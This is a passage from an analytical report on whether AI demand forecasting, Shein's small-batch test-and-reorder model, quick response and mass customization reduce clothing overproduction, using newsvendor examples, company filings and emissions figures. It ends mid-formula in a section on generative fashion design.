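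| Price | Standard deviation | Order | Expected full-price sales | Expected leftovers | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €30 | 300 | 1,237 | 963 | 274 | €19,550 |
| €30 | 150 | 1,119 | 982 | 137 | €20,775 |
| €10 | 300 | 798 | 753 | 45 | €1,237 |
| €10 | 150 | 899 | 876 | 22 | €1,619 |

Leftovers halve in both cases because they are proportional to the standard deviation, but total production moves in opposite directions. At €30 the chain had been ordering extra to avoid missing profitable sales, and with a better forecast it orders 118 fewer garments. At €10 it had been limiting its order to avoid leftovers, and with a better forecast it orders 101 more. In the €10 case, about 22 fewer garments are left over and people buy about 123 more. If each garment does the same harm wherever it ends up, total harm rises by about an eighth, unless some of those buyers would otherwise have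 bought something similar elsewhere.

The turning point comes where a missed sale and a leftover cost the same, which is at a price of €14 in this example. Most clothing sells at full price for well over its manufacturing cost, as in the €30 case, but a missed sale often costs a shop less than that margin. Each sale also brings delivery and return costs, and a customer who finds one dress sold out may buy another. The simulations in *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (2025) pass some of the unmet demand for a sold-out product to similar products in the same store. An online shop that sells the €8 garment for €20 and spends €7 per sale on delivery and returns has a *Cu* of only €5. This is less than the cost of a leftover, so better forecasts mean larger orders.

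Real demand is also lopsided. At Zalando a few articles sell in large numbers and most don't sell at all on most days. The occasional hits pull the mean well above the typical outcome, so a cautious buyer orders below the mean more often. If demand follows a lognormal distribution (a common lopsided curve) with a standard deviation as large as its mean, a perfect forecast would raise the average order at any price below about €20.

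Better forecasts can also increase volume by making more styles worth launching. Suppose it costs €1,500 to design, photograph and market the €10 style. With the old forecast, the chain expects to earn €1,237 before that cost, so it doesn't launch the style. With the new one, it expects to earn €1,619, so it launches the style and makes 899 garments.

Some improvements in accuracy raise forecasts. Sales records understate demand whenever a product sells out, so a model trained on them learns to predict too little. Kunz and colleagues correct for this at Zalando by using the normal split of sales between sizes. If L and XL are out of stock, the program estimates how many would have sold from the sales of S and M. *Initial demand prediction for new fashion products* also adjusts for stock-outs, using sales from a Turkish fast-fashion company, and reports significantly lower forecasting errors.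 A company that bases its orders on the corrected forecasts will tend to order more.

Halving the error is a generous assumption, since the best method on Visuelle had an error only one eighth lower than the simplest. An improvement of that size would cut the €30 style's expected leftovers from 274 to about 240 and its order from 1,237 to about 1,208. A company that can delay part of its production until it sees early sales may reduce its uncertainty by more than that.

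### Evidence from retailers

The weakest evidence comes from vendors. In *GenAI for demand forecasting in fashion retail*, Fractal claims it "significantly reduced the forecast error" for a leading apparel and footwear brand. Fractal doesn't name the brand or say how large the reduction was, and a lower error wouldn't by itself show that the brand made or discarded less.

Skenderi and colleagues used Nunalie's real sales to test ways of setting first orders. The company's rule was to take last year's average sales for products of the same category, color and fabric and add 60%. Its orders differed from actual sales in the first six weeks by an average of 314 garments per product, compared with 262 for GTM-Transformer and 271 for averaging the sales of products with similar attributes. The averaging method therefore achieved about four fifths of the improvement without a neural network. Much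 of the gain may have come from dropping the extra 60%. One of the neural networks did worse than the company's rule.

The researchers valued each garment of error at $25, whether it was one too many or one too few. The $683,372 advantage of forecasting over the company's rule, cited earlier as a loss the company would have avoided, is the difference between two such totals, and the company wouldn't have saved that much money. The amounts also look too large. A forecast's error over six weeks can't exceed the sum of its weekly errors, which for GTM-Transformer averaged 31 garments a week, or about 186 in all. The reported six-week error is 262, so the ranking of the methods is more believable than the dollar figures.

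The results also don't show how many garments would have gone unsold. Skenderi and colleagues mention that Nunalie never sold out of a product in its first six weeks. This makes the data unusually clean, since sales equal demand, and it suggests that the company was ordering generously. With high margins, this may have been the profitable choice.

Myntra, an Indian online fashion retailer, has used a newsvendor-type rule to decide where to place stock rather than how much to make. Each region has a local warehouse, and a central one fills the orders that the local warehouses can't. In *An Application of Newsboy Problem in Supply Chain Optimisation of Online Fashion*, Chandramouli, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) wanted to fill as many orders as possible locally without crowding the local warehouses. For each item, their program maximizes the expected share of orders filled minus a penalty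 for the stock it sends, measured against the previous week's sales. A weight, *r*, sets the size of the penalty.

Chandramouli and colleagues compared their method with Myntra's earlier model, a regression trained on squared error, using past data for one week at 12 warehouses. On a simple average across the warehouses, the share of orders filled locally rose from 31% to 44%, while the stock sent fell from 1.35 to 0.89 times the previous week's sales. The share of orders filled locally rose at every warehouse, and the stock ratio fell at eight and rose slightly at three. They credit the improvement to optimizing the business goals directly instead of the forecast error.

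The results depend heavily on the weight *r*. At the first warehouse, lowering *r* from 0.1 to 0.025 more than tripled the stock ratio, from 0.85 to 3.07, but raised the share of orders filled only from 36% to 44%. A manager who cares mainly about fast delivery can therefore fill a warehouse with clothes for a small gain in service. All of these garments existed before the program ran, so the test did not directly measure its effect on production.

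*The Integrated Size and Price Optimization Problem* (2014) describes a controlled experiment in which a fashion discounter tested a method for planning sizes and prices together on 81 articles between May and September 2011. The researchers matched the participating branches into 30 pairs by size, revenue and similar figures. The discounter could not give them a realistic figure for the cost of a markdown, so they left that cost out of the model. The newsvendor rule assumes that a company knows what a leftover item costs, but this discounter apparently didn't know an important part of that cost.

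Experiments that compare products instead of shops can mislead. If a retailer uses a new forecast for half its products and the forecast raises their stock targets, those products take up more of the shared warehouse space, leaving less for the other half, which then sells less. This makes the new forecast look better than it is. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* shows this effect in simulations based on real demand data when warehouse space is tight or moderately tight.

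Zalando has used its forecasting model since 2019, mostly after deciding how much stock to order. The company orders much of its stock long before a season, receives it at the start, and can't reorder it. The model predicts each article's demand for the next 26 weeks at 15 discount levels, from 0 to 70%, and an optimizer chooses the most profitable prices. During the end-of-season sale of 2022, the model's error was 0.491, compared with 0.877 for a forecast that repeated the previous week's demand. *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce* (2026) describes a newer system designed for sales campaigns, in a pricing operation that covers about 600,000 products at a time. The discounts in that operation are meant to keep slow-selling products from piling up.

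Better discounting probably reduces unsold stock, since it finds buyers for clothes that already exist, but it also gives the chain a reason to order more next time. If the chain in the example could clear its leftovers for €6 each instead of €2, it would lose only €2 on each, and the newsvendor rule would raise the order from 1,237 to about 1,415. About 426 garments would miss their full-price sale, up from 274. The chain might end the season with no unsold stock, but it would have made about 178 more garments of each such style.

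## Shein's small-batch testing and reordering

In the newsvendor problem, a chain places its whole order before it has sold anything. Shein instead orders a small batch of each new style, puts it on sale, and orders more only if the style sells. Shein calls this system Large-scale Automated Test and Reorder (LATR) and first tried it in 2014, according to KrASIA's *Shein launches Hong Kong public offering with its efficiency model in focus*.

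Much of what is public about LATR comes from Shein's *Post Hearing Information Pack*, a draft prospectus that the company released in July 2026 before listing its shares in Hong Kong. The draft carries a warning that its contents are incomplete and may change materially. Shein issued the final prospectus on August 24. *Shein's IPO* (2026), an analysis by the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, found the final version very close to the draft, except that Shein had cut the slogan "We believe in doing well by doing good."

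### From the app to the factory and back

The process starts with data on how people use Shein's app and website. *Our On-Demand Business Model*, a page on the company's website, calls these data "demand signals" and says they inform Shein's designs. Shein's in-house designers (more than 370 in June 2026), its manufacturers or independent designers then design a new style, and a factory makes a first batch of about 100 to 200 items. The batch goes to a Shein warehouse, usually in mainland China, and the style goes on sale.

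Software then tracks each product's sales in real time and, according to Shein in the July draft, calculates when to reorder and how much. Shein places large orders for styles that sell well. The software chooses the factory by "expertise, price, capacity and other factors", and looks for factories with idle capacity. Restocking can take as few as five days. Shein's founder, Sky Xu, said in a speech covered in Yicai Global's *Shein's Founder Says Chinese Online Retailer Maintained Rapid Growth in 2025* that customer feedback can directly trigger a factory reorder or a change to the style.

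Shein calls the last step traffic optimization. Its algorithms personalize each customer's display, putting the products most likely to appeal to that customer in the most prominent places. This complicates the test because the software measures demand at whatever exposure Shein gave the style, and a style that few people see will sell few units however good it is.

Small first batches limit the loss when a style fails. In the earlier example of a €30 style, the chain ordered 1,237 garments and lost €6 on each one left over, so it would have lost €7,422 if none had sold. With a first batch of 150, it would have lost €900, provided the smaller batch cost no more per garment to make.

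The system needs factories that can start work at short notice. Shein had about 7,500 contract manufacturers in 2025. Its standard contract guarantees them no minimum purchase, and either side can end it with 30 days' notice. Shein gives them free software to manage orders and says its scale brings them a more predictable flow of work. Public Eye argues that suppliers and their workers bear the burden of flexibility, and that the pressure for speed drives excessive overtime. Both could be true of different factories. But when a retailer waits to order until it knows what sells, factories have to keep machines and people available, so they take on part of the risk the retailer used to bear of being left with unsold clothes.

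Shein acknowledges that testing and reordering is not a new strategy. Zara, the Spanish chain owned by Inditex, built the best-known earlier version. It produced much of its trend-led clothing in small runs in or near Spain, and used sales data and reports from shop managers to decide what to make next. Zara's shops have limited space, so each new style has to replace an old one on the rack, while an app can add new styles without removing old ones.

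### Two million styles

About 273 million customers in roughly 160 markets placed at least one order with Shein in 2025. Shein offered more than 2 million styles of clothing at the end of March 2026, and added an average of about 4,700 new ones each day in the first quarter. Each color of a T-shirt counts as a separate style, so the number of designs is smaller. Both style figures come from the August prospectus and are repeated by Deloitte (2026), whose Hong Kong firm audited Shein's accounts.

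If every new style gets its own first batch of 100 to 200 garments, 4,700 styles a day means 470,000 to 940,000 test garments a day, or 42 to 85 million in the quarter. Customers placed 251 million orders in the same three months. The comparison is rough, since some orders contain several garments and others none, but it suggests that reorders make up most of the clothing Shein sells.

For this reason, a low unsold share overall is compatible with a high failure rate among new styles. Suppose a company tests 1,000 styles in batches of 150, and 300 of them fail, each leaving half its batch unsold. That is 22,500 leftover garments, or 15% of the test production. The company then reorders 850,000 garments of the successful styles and fails to sell 1% of them, which adds 8,500. In total, it has 31,000 leftovers out of a million garments, or 3.1%, even though three in ten styles failed. (These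 numbers are invented, since Shein's unsold share is a single figure for the whole company.)

### What earns a reorder

Shein has not published its formula for reorders, but its description of the process makes the main inputs clear. It reorders styles that sell well soon after launch and gives the work to factories that are cheap, capable and available. Because each test costs little, Shein also has a financial incentive to run a great many of them.

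This system can't distinguish a customer who wears a dress once and throws it away from one who wears it for five years, at least until the next purchase, which the first will probably make sooner. The sales record also doesn't show whether a purchase replaced one from another shop, or how much water and dye the factory used.

Shein sets minimum standards for some of these missing quantities. It has outside laboratories test samples of its clothing for tear strength, pilling, colorfastness and chemicals, and it carried out more than 800,000 clothing inspections in 2025. Auditors grade suppliers from A to E, and a factory that causes serious pollution has to fix the problem quickly or lose Shein's business. Shein dropped five suppliers in 2025, counting all types of violations.

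A minimum standard gives a factory no reason to exceed it. Shein does reward suppliers graded A or B with opportunities to work on a product line with at least 30% "preferred" materials, such as recycled polyester. But only about 7% of its own-brand textile products met that line's standards in 2025. The "other factors" Shein considers when choosing a factory might also include environmental performance, but it doesn't name them.

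### How much Shein fails to sell

The July draft puts Shein's "unsold inventory percentage" in the low single digits. The draft gives no exact figure, but the accounts provide a partial check. The stock values in the table come from Shein's *Accountants’ Report on Historical Financial Information* (2026), part of the August prospectus. The report repeats the draft's figures for write-downs, the losses a company records when its stock loses value or becomes unsellable. The turnover days, the average time goods stay in stock, come from the draft.

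| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock at the end of the period | $1,637m | $1,500m | $1,261m | $1,384m |
| Inventory turnover | 35 days | 34 days | 36 days | 38 days (12 months to March) |
| Write-downs | $121m | $199m | $185m | $47m |
| Write-downs as a share of cost of sales | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% | 1.8% |

These figures are low for the trade. Inditex holds its stock for 71 days, Uniqlo's owner Fast Retailing for 114 and Adidas for 164, according to Bamboo Works' *Shein does fast fashion*. Shein's claim to have unusually little unsold stock is believable, because a company that failed to sell a fifth of what it bought, the share that the European Environment Agency's sources suggest is typical, would struggle to turn its stock over in five weeks year after year.

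But the write-downs don't confirm the percentage, because they measure lost value, not the number of garments. If Shein buys a dress for $6, hopes to sell it for $20 and clears it at a price that still covers its costs, it records no write-down. The share of write-downs is still small, but it rose from 1.6% in the first quarter of 2025 to 1.8% in the same quarter of 2026.

The percentage also depends on whose stock is counted. Since 2022 Shein has run a marketplace where other merchants sell goods they make or buy themselves. Service revenue, mostly fees from these merchants, grew from 2.7% of Shein's revenue in 2023 to 14.3% in early 2026. Shein has no cost of sales on marketplace goods, so if a merchant can't sell them, the merchant normally takes the loss and it doesn't appear in Shein's write-downs. As the marketplace grows, Shein's inventory figures cover a smaller share of what people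 buy through its app.

Unused fabric is a similar case. Shein says on its website that it does not "over-purchase raw materials", but according to the July draft, its contract manufacturers buy the fabric. If a factory stocks up on fabric for a reorder that never comes, it is left with deadstock, even if Shein's warehouse is empty. Shein also claims a "low, single-digit percentage of production waste", which sounds like the inventory claim but could refer to something else, such as scraps from cutting. Shein reports that it rescued about 10,500 meters of leftover fabric from elsewhere in 2025, which is enough for several thousand garments at most and probably less than its first batches use in a day.

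### Shein's definition of overproduction

Shein says its model "by design, helps us minimise overproduction and inventory waste." Public Eye reports that the August prospectus defines overproduction only as unsold goods, and calls this definition misleading. The *Glossary of Technical Terms* in Shein's July draft defines "apparel styles" and "order frequency" but not overproduction.

Public Eye objects that the prospectus definition leaves out the shortening of production cycles, the 4,700 new styles a day and the constant marketing, and concludes that Shein "accelerates the dynamics that drive" overproduction. The objection is correct, since the definition does not include total volume. The conclusion goes further by making a claim about how Shein's system affects the amount of clothing people buy.

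Shein doesn't report how many garments it makes, so orders are the nearest substitute.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active customers | 186 million | 230 million | 273 million |
| Orders per customer | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Total orders | 715 million | 919 million | 1,078 million |
| Marketing expenses | $3.5bn | $4.2bn | $6.2bn |

Orders rose by 51% in two years, and more than 90% of that growth came from new customers. Customer numbers grew by an average of 21% a year, while the average customer continued to order about four times a year. In the 12 months to March 2026, that average fell to 3.9 orders.

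This is some evidence against the idea that the constant supply of new styles makes each shopper order more and more often, but it is weak because the average mixes old and new customers. Someone who joins in November and orders once counts as an active customer with one order for the year. When millions of people join each year, long-standing customers could be ordering more often without any change in the average. Shein also says its customers have been staying longer and shopping across more categories. The number of garments per order may also have changed.

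Shein needed more than small test batches to attract 87 million new customers. It credits the growth in orders in 2025 to new products, expansion into more markets, promotions and advertising. Its marketing expenses rose by 49% that year. According to Public Eye, Shein plans to spend 40% of the net proceeds of its share sale on technology, 40% on global marketing, and 10% on sustainability and corporate responsibility.

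A rough calculation shows that sales growth can offset the production saved by reducing unsold stock. A retailer that fails to sell 21% of its clothes has to make 100 garments to sell 79. If it reduces the unsold share to 3%, it needs to make only about 81, almost a fifth fewer. But once its sales have grown by 23%, it is making 100 garments again. Shein's orders grew by an average of 23% a year between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, and with no change in what people order, one year of growth would offset the whole saving.

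However, growth in orders may overstate growth in Shein's own production. In 2025 orders rose by 17%, but Shein's cost of sales fell by 12%, from $15.2 billion to $13.4 billion. Shein attributes the fall to the growth of its marketplace, changes in its pricing, lower costs and exchange rates. Shein may have ordered only a few more garments from its own factories than the year before, or even fewer, with other merchants supplying the rest of what shoppers bought. Those goods also had to be made.

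Some of the new customers also switched to Shein from other shops, which then sold less. Shein's order numbers can't show how many switched. If most did, Shein's growth added less to the world's total volume of clothing than to its own. The case against Shein on total volume is therefore plausible but unproven. The numbers do show that a company can have little unsold stock while its orders grow rapidly.

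### Emissions and air freight

Emissions are a better test of the company's environmental claims than unsold stock, because emissions figures are supposed to cover every garment, sold or not. The July draft gives these figures for three years. Scope 1 and 2 cover emissions from Shein's own operations and from generating the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers the rest of its supply chain, from fiber to delivery. The last row divides total emissions by total orders.

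| Million tonnes of CO2-equivalent | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Scope 3, within Shein's 2030 target | 18.1 | 20.4 | 19.0 |
| Scope 3, outside the target | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.5 |
| Total | 21.3 | 26.2 | 25.6 |
| Per order | 29.8 kg | 28.5 kg | 23.8 kg |

Shein's total emissions rose by 23% in 2024 and fell by 2% in 2025, which left them 20% above their 2023 level. Emissions per order fell by 20% over the same two years, but the number of orders grew enough to raise the total. The fall per order may partly reflect a change in what people buy, since clothing fell from 69% to 64% of revenue. Shein also changed its method of calculation in both 2024 and 2025 and recalculated earlier years, so small changes in the figures may not mean much.

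Shein has promised to cut Scope 3 emissions by 25% between 2023 and 2030, a target approved by the Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' climate plans. In 2025 the emissions that count toward the target were 5% above their 2023 level, so Shein would have to cut them by about 29% by 2030. Scope 3 emissions outside the target more than doubled and account for almost four fifths of the total increase in Scope 3. The draft's table doesn't break them down by source.

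Shein says in its *2024 Sustainability and Social Impact Report* (2025) that it has begun to see reductions, "specifically in our Scope 1 and 2 emissions in 2024". According to the July draft, those emissions fell by about 1,400 tonnes that year, while Scope 3 emissions rose by 4.9 million tonnes. The 1,400-tonne reduction depends on the accounting method. The table uses the market-based method, which gives Shein credit for buying renewable power. Under the location-based method, which uses the average emissions of the local grid, Shein's electricity emissions rose by a third.

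The emissions table has no separate line for air freight, although Shein's business model makes it hard to avoid. Goods from its central warehouses in mainland China brought in more than 90% of its revenue in 2025, and more than 90% of orders arrived within ten business days of dispatch. Delivery that fast usually rules out container ships for destinations beyond China and its neighbors. Oman Observer's *Low-cost retailer Shein seeks up to $1.8 billion in Hong Kong IPO* reports that the goods often travel by air. Shein says it is improving its air routes and switching to trucks for shorter journeys.

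Public Eye also points to Shein's spending on fulfillment, which was $19.1 billion in 2025, or 45.6% of its revenue, compared with 32.1% on the products themselves. Public Eye considers air cargo a likely key driver, but the fulfillment total also includes warehouse rent, wages, packaging and customs duties. It also covers deliveries of marketplace products, which Shein doesn't buy. The total can't be converted into a figure for emissions.

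Central warehouses help keep unsold stock low. A chain that ships clothes to 160 countries in advance has to guess how many each country will buy, and it can run out of a dress in France while the same dress goes unsold in Mexico. Shein can hold its stock centrally and send each dress to whoever orders it, so weak demand in one country can offset strong demand in another. But each order then travels far and fast on its own, which probably raises transport emissions.

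New customs rules in the United States and Europe are pushing Shein to hold more stock abroad. Shipping clothes in bulk by sea causes far lower emissions than sending parcels by air, but Shein will have to decide where to send the clothes before it knows who will buy them.

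## Whether producing on demand reduces total material use

A factory can restock a dress in five days only if it can get the fabric at once, so someone has to buy or make the fabric before anyone knows which styles will sell.

Long and Gui (2023), in *Waste Not Want Not?*, used a mathematical model to study quick response, which means holding back part of production until early sales indicate demand. They found that quick response reduces unsold garments but can increase both the amount of fabric a firm buys and its total deadstock of unsold garments and leftover fabric.

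### Buying fabric before demand is known

The firm in the model decides in two stages. First it buys enough fabric for *x* garments and sews *q* of them. Then it learns the demand and can sew more until its fabric runs out. Late sewing costs more per garment because it requires overtime or rush work. The firm throws away whatever is left.

Suppose a style sells for €20. The fabric for one garment costs €4, and sewing it costs €8 in advance or €9 at short notice. Demand will be either 50 or 150 garments, with even odds.

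Without quick response, the firm has to sew everything in advance. The first 50 garments are certain to sell and earn €8 each, or €400 in total. Each additional garment costs €12 but brings in only €10 on average, because it sells half the time, so the firm makes only 50. If demand is 150, it turns away 100 customers.

With quick response, the firm can buy extra fabric for €4 a garment and wait. If demand is high, it sews the garment for €9 and sells it for €20, a gain of €11. If demand is low, it throws the fabric away. The average gain is €5.50, which is more than the fabric costs, so the firm buys fabric for all 150 garments and sews the first 50 in advance.

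| | Without quick response | With quick response |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric bought (in garments) | 50 | 150 |
| Expected garments sewn | 50 | 100 |
| Expected sales | 50 | 100 |
| Expected unsold garments | 0 | 0 |
| Expected unused fabric (in garments) | 0 | 50 |
| Expected profit | €400 | €550 |

When a firm can postpone sewing, it loses less money if it buys material for high demand that doesn't arrive. The loss falls from €12 to €4 a garment, so the firm buys material for 100 more garments. The waste-to-consumption ratio, which is expected deadstock divided by expected units sold, rises from 0 to 0.5. A company that counted only unsold garments would record no waste in either case.

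### When quick response saves material

The effect depends on what the firm would have done without quick response. In this example, at any price between €12 and €17, even the cheaper risk of buying extra fabric is unprofitable, so the firm makes 50 garments with or without quick response. Between €17 and €24, quick response triples the fabric order.

At prices above €24, a firm without quick response would sew 150 garments in advance and throw away 50 of them on average. With quick response, it still orders fabric for 150 garments but sews only 100 on average. It wastes the same amount of material on average, but the waste is uncut fabric, so the firm avoids the unnecessary sewing. Quick response therefore reduces environmental harm at these prices, unless the rush work is much dirtier than sewing in advance.

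With only two possible levels of demand, the firm's order jumps from one to the other. When demand can take any value in a range, the firm buys more fabric at every price at which it uses quick response. Without quick response, it buys fabric until the chance of needing another unit falls to

P(*D* > *x*) = (fabric cost + sewing cost) / price

With quick response, it continues until

P(*D* > *x*) = fabric cost / (price − late sewing cost)

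At €20, the first rule gives 60% and the second about 36%. The next table applies both rules to a style whose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 200, so average demand is the same as before.

| Price | Quick response | Fabric bought | Garments sewn | Garments sold | Unsold garments | Unused fabric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| €20 | No | 80 | 80 | 64 | 16 | 0 |
| €20 | Yes | 127 | 88 | 87 | 1 | 39 |
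| €30 | No | 120 | 120 | 84 | 36 | 0 |
| €30 | Yes | 162 | 98 | 96 | 1 | 64 |

Unsold garments almost disappear at both prices, but total deadstock rises from 16 to about 40 at €20 and from 36 to about 65 at €30. At €30 the firm also sews about 22 fewer garments, partly offsetting the 42 extra units of fabric. Counting production alone, quick response would do less harm only if sewing a garment did nearly twice as much harm as making its fabric. That seems unlikely for most clothes, since making textiles uses a lot of water and energy and pollutes heavily.

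Long and Gui added carbon figures to a version of the model with this evenly spread demand. Quick response raised emissions whenever a garment's price was less than about 21 times its sewing cost. If fabric costs three times as much as sewing, that covers every garment with a gross margin below about 81%, which is nearly all clothing. The calculation includes the emissions from wearing the additional clothes sold, but it doesn't subtract the emissions from clothes those customers would have bought elsewhere.

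In Wisconsin School of Business' *Xiaoyang Long Examines Waste Reduction in Fashion’s Upstream Supply Chain* (2025), Long says the study shows only that extra waste at the start of the supply chain sometimes outweighs the savings at the end, not that the net effect is always negative.

The model also assumes that the fabric suits only one style. A printed satin may have no other use, but a factory can make plain cotton jersey into hundreds of styles. Suppose each of those styles has a demand of 50 or 150, independently of the others. Average demand will be close to 100 per style, because the hits and the failures offset each other. A firm with quick response would buy fabric for about 100 garments per style and use nearly all of it. At €30, that is a third less fabric than the 150 per style it would buy without quick response. At €20, it is still twice as much as without quick response, though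 customers now buy nearly all of the extra clothes. Sharing fabric helps much less if demand for every style falls at once, as it might in a recession.

Some new software is meant to delay the fabric purchase itself. Global Fashion Agenda's *Managing Excess Inventory* describes Manny AI, which matches brands' demand with mills' available fabric and factories' free capacity. It is meant to reduce total production and cut lead times from 12 months to three weeks. If brands could wait to see demand before buying fabric, they would have no reason to buy it on a guess, though mills might make it on a guess instead. But Manny AI is also meant to make small batches cheaper, and in the model, cheaper late sewing leads a firm to buy more fabric if it still has to buy in advance.

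### Selling the leftover fabric

Long and Gui use "upcycling" to mean making new clothes from deadstock fabric. The firm sells its unused fabric to another company, and the resale value makes overbuying even cheaper.

If an upcycler pays €3 for each garment's worth of leftover fabric in the €20 case from the last table, the firm raises its fabric order from 127 garments' worth to 175, more than double the 80 it bought without quick response. On average, it sells about 76 garments' worth to the upcycler, and its deadstock falls to about one garment.

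Whether upcycling reduces total fabric use depends on what the upcycler would have done otherwise. If it would have bought 76 units of new fabric, upcycling cuts the two companies' combined use from 203 units to 175. If none of the upcycled clothes would otherwise have been made, upcycling raises combined use from 127 units to 175. The two companies break even when about 48 of the 76 units replace new fabric.

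Upcycled clothes may also compete with the firm's own. The firm may then prefer to throw away some or all of its leftover fabric rather than sell it to an upcycler, especially if the upcycler pays little. Long and Gui found cases in which this competition made total deadstock higher with upcycling than without it, because the firm bought more fabric in the hope of selling the surplus and then chose not to sell it.

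Upcycling is still too rare to have much influence on how much fabric companies order. According to Trellis' *Inside Shein’s plan to recycle ‘deadstock’ material into new clothing*, Shein bought 21,792 square yards of deadstock fabric in 2023 and calculated that this avoided the 29 tonnes of CO2-equivalent that making the same material from scratch would have emitted. That figure is right only if Shein would otherwise have bought new fabric and the sellers don't order more next time because they now have a buyer for their leftovers.

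### Customized clothes alongside standard ones

Mass customization goes further than quick response, since the company makes each garment only after a customer orders it to personal specifications. A company that made all its clothes this way would have no unsold garments. But Alptekinoğlu and Örsdemir (2022), in *Is Adopting Mass Customization a Path to Environmentally Sustainable Fashion?*, think clothing companies are more likely to add customized products to a standard range, and found that this can increase the leftover stock of standard products.

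In the model, customers' tastes lie along a line, and the company chooses how many standard products to place on it. Customers will pay less for a product the further it is from their taste. Each additional product adds a fixed cost, and the company has to stock standard products before it knows whether the market will be large or small. A customized product fits the customer's taste exactly, but the customer has to wait for it.

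Once a company offers customization, it can serve customers with unusual tastes through its customized range. Each standard product then only has to appeal to people whose tastes are close to it, so the company can charge more for it. At a higher price, the company loses more on each missed sale, so under the newsvendor rule it stocks more of the product.

For example, suppose that a standard shirt costs €5 to make and that the market is equally likely to be large or small. At €9, a shirt that sells only in the large market brings in €4.50 on average, less than it costs to make, so the company stocks for the small market. If customization lets the company raise the price to €11, that shirt brings in €5.50 on average, and the company stocks for the large market. In Alptekinoğlu and Örsdemir's fashion-based figures, the market has either 25,000 or 87,500 customers. If the company stocks for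 87,500 and only 25,000 come, 71% of its standard stock is left over.

Total sales can rise as well, because the company now serves people whom none of its standard products suited. Faster customization can add to the problem, because a shorter wait sometimes leads the company to switch from stocking its standard range cautiously to stocking it generously when the products are cheap or mid-priced.

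The results are better for a company that was already stocking for the large market. Customization then replaces some standard products that would have gone unsold, and it can raise profit while reducing harm. In a UC Riverside article (2022), Örsdemir says customization helps when there is a lot of overproduction and can make matters worse when there isn't. Quick response follows a similar pattern in the two-demand example, where it reduced sewing only at prices that had already led the firm to make too much.

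### Faster supply chains and what customers buy instead

A company can also respond to demand faster by changing where it makes its clothes or how it ships them. *Sustainability Implications of Supply Chain Responsiveness* (Tuna and Swinney, 2023) compares a slow, cheap supply chain with three faster ones. One of the faster chains keeps production offshore but speeds up manufacturing and delivery, another moves all production closer to customers, and the third moves only part of it.

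A fast supply chain can do more or less environmental harm than a slow one. In *Assessing the Environmental Cost of Supply Chains*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Swinney explains that a fast chain can prevent enough surplus to offset the extra emissions from air freight. But it also lets the company make more when demand is unexpectedly high. Swinney adds that moving production closer is always better for the environment than speeding up shipping.

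Two of the paper's results seem to conflict. Highly variable demand makes a fast chain especially likely to increase harm, but a fast chain is also most likely to be best for both profit and the environment when demand is highly variable and customers who can't get the product buy something much dirtier instead. When demand varies, a fast chain can meet sudden peaks that a slow one can't. Whether meeting them is harmful depends on what customers would have done if the product had been unavailable.

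In Swinney's example, a customer who finds electric cars sold out may buy a gasoline car instead. Clothing rarely offers such a clear contrast. In the first €20 example, quick response added 50 sales on average. Suppose that making the fabric for one garment does two units of harm and sewing it does one, ignoring wear and disposal. The firm's total harm then rises from 150 units to 400. Quick response reduces harm overall only if each of the 50 extra customers would otherwise have bought something that does more than five units of harm, or about 1.7 times as much as the firm's own garment. Customers who would have bought a similar shirt elsewhere or kept wearing an old one don't meet that condition.

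### Assumptions and missing tests

Papavassilopoulos and colleagues object that Long and Gui assume the firm knows the odds of each level of demand, and that all levels are equally likely. The equal odds matter for the emissions threshold but not for the fabric result, since the two buying rules work for any range of demand. Assuming the firm knows the odds is a stronger assumption. In simulations by Papavassilopoulos and colleagues, policies designed for one pattern of demand performed much worse when the pattern changed slightly. They also found that a firm that caps its waste-to-consumption ratio can use quick response to earn more and waste less than a firm without quick response.

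The firm in Long and Gui's model also learns the exact demand before it sews the second batch. Real companies learn less from early sales, as the Visuelle restocking forecasts showed, so sewing late would leave them with more than the one unsold garment per style in the table.

This model also fixes the number of styles and their quality. Long and Nasiry (2022) let the firm choose both in *Sustainability in the Fast Fashion Industry*. Becker (2022) explains in *Fast Fashion Business Model May Speed Up Environmental Decline* that a firm that can't add styles may spend the savings from quick response on better clothes, while a firm that can will spend them on more styles.

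All of these results come from mathematics and simulations. The Wisconsin article describes Long and Gui's findings as "based on the data", but they come from a model. Research on quick response has mostly measured its effect on profit, and there appears to be no study comparing a clothing company's fabric purchases before and after it adopted the practice.

The evidence on customization is almost as limited. Alptekinoğlu and Örsdemir know of only one relevant experiment, a laboratory study suggesting that people may use customized products for longer. If that holds outside the laboratory, it would favor customization, because people would replace their clothes less often. They also want researchers to check whether, at real companies, the cost of variety rises with the square of the number of products and environmental harm rises in proportion to the quantity made, as they assume.

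Testing the fabric result directly would require records of how much fabric a retailer and its suppliers bought for each garment sold. The retailer's own accounts would not be enough if its suppliers buy the fabric.

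## Generating new designs: variety, quality and volume

Test and reorder depends on a steady supply of new designs. Traditionally, a designer drew each one, and the company paid for a sewn sample and a photograph before showing it to shoppers. An image generator can turn a short written description into a realistic picture of a garment that doesn't exist yet, so a company can offer many more styles for the same money.

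### Steering a generator toward designs that sell

An engineer first trains the generator on product photographs. If it is a diffusion model, the training program adds random noise to each photograph, and the model learns to predict that noise. The objective is to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise. The trained model generates plausible clothes, but they won't necessarily be popular.

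The engineer therefore trains a second model to score images, using records of what people clicked on, bought or picked. The company can then generate many images and keep those with the highest scores, or fine-tune the generator (train it further) to produce high-scoring images more often. But if a company generates 1,000 dresses and keeps the ten with the highest scores, some of those ten were selected because the scoring model overrated them.

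An early system of this kind joined a recommender to an image generator. Kang, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Visually-Aware Fashion Recommendation and Design with Generative Image Models*, trained the recommender on Amazon reviews by about 65,000 people, treating a review as a sign of interest. The recommender learned to give items a person had reviewed higher scores than items the person hadn't. The generator was a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real photographs. To design an item for one shopper, the program searched for the image with the highest value of

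preference score − η × (realism score − 1)²

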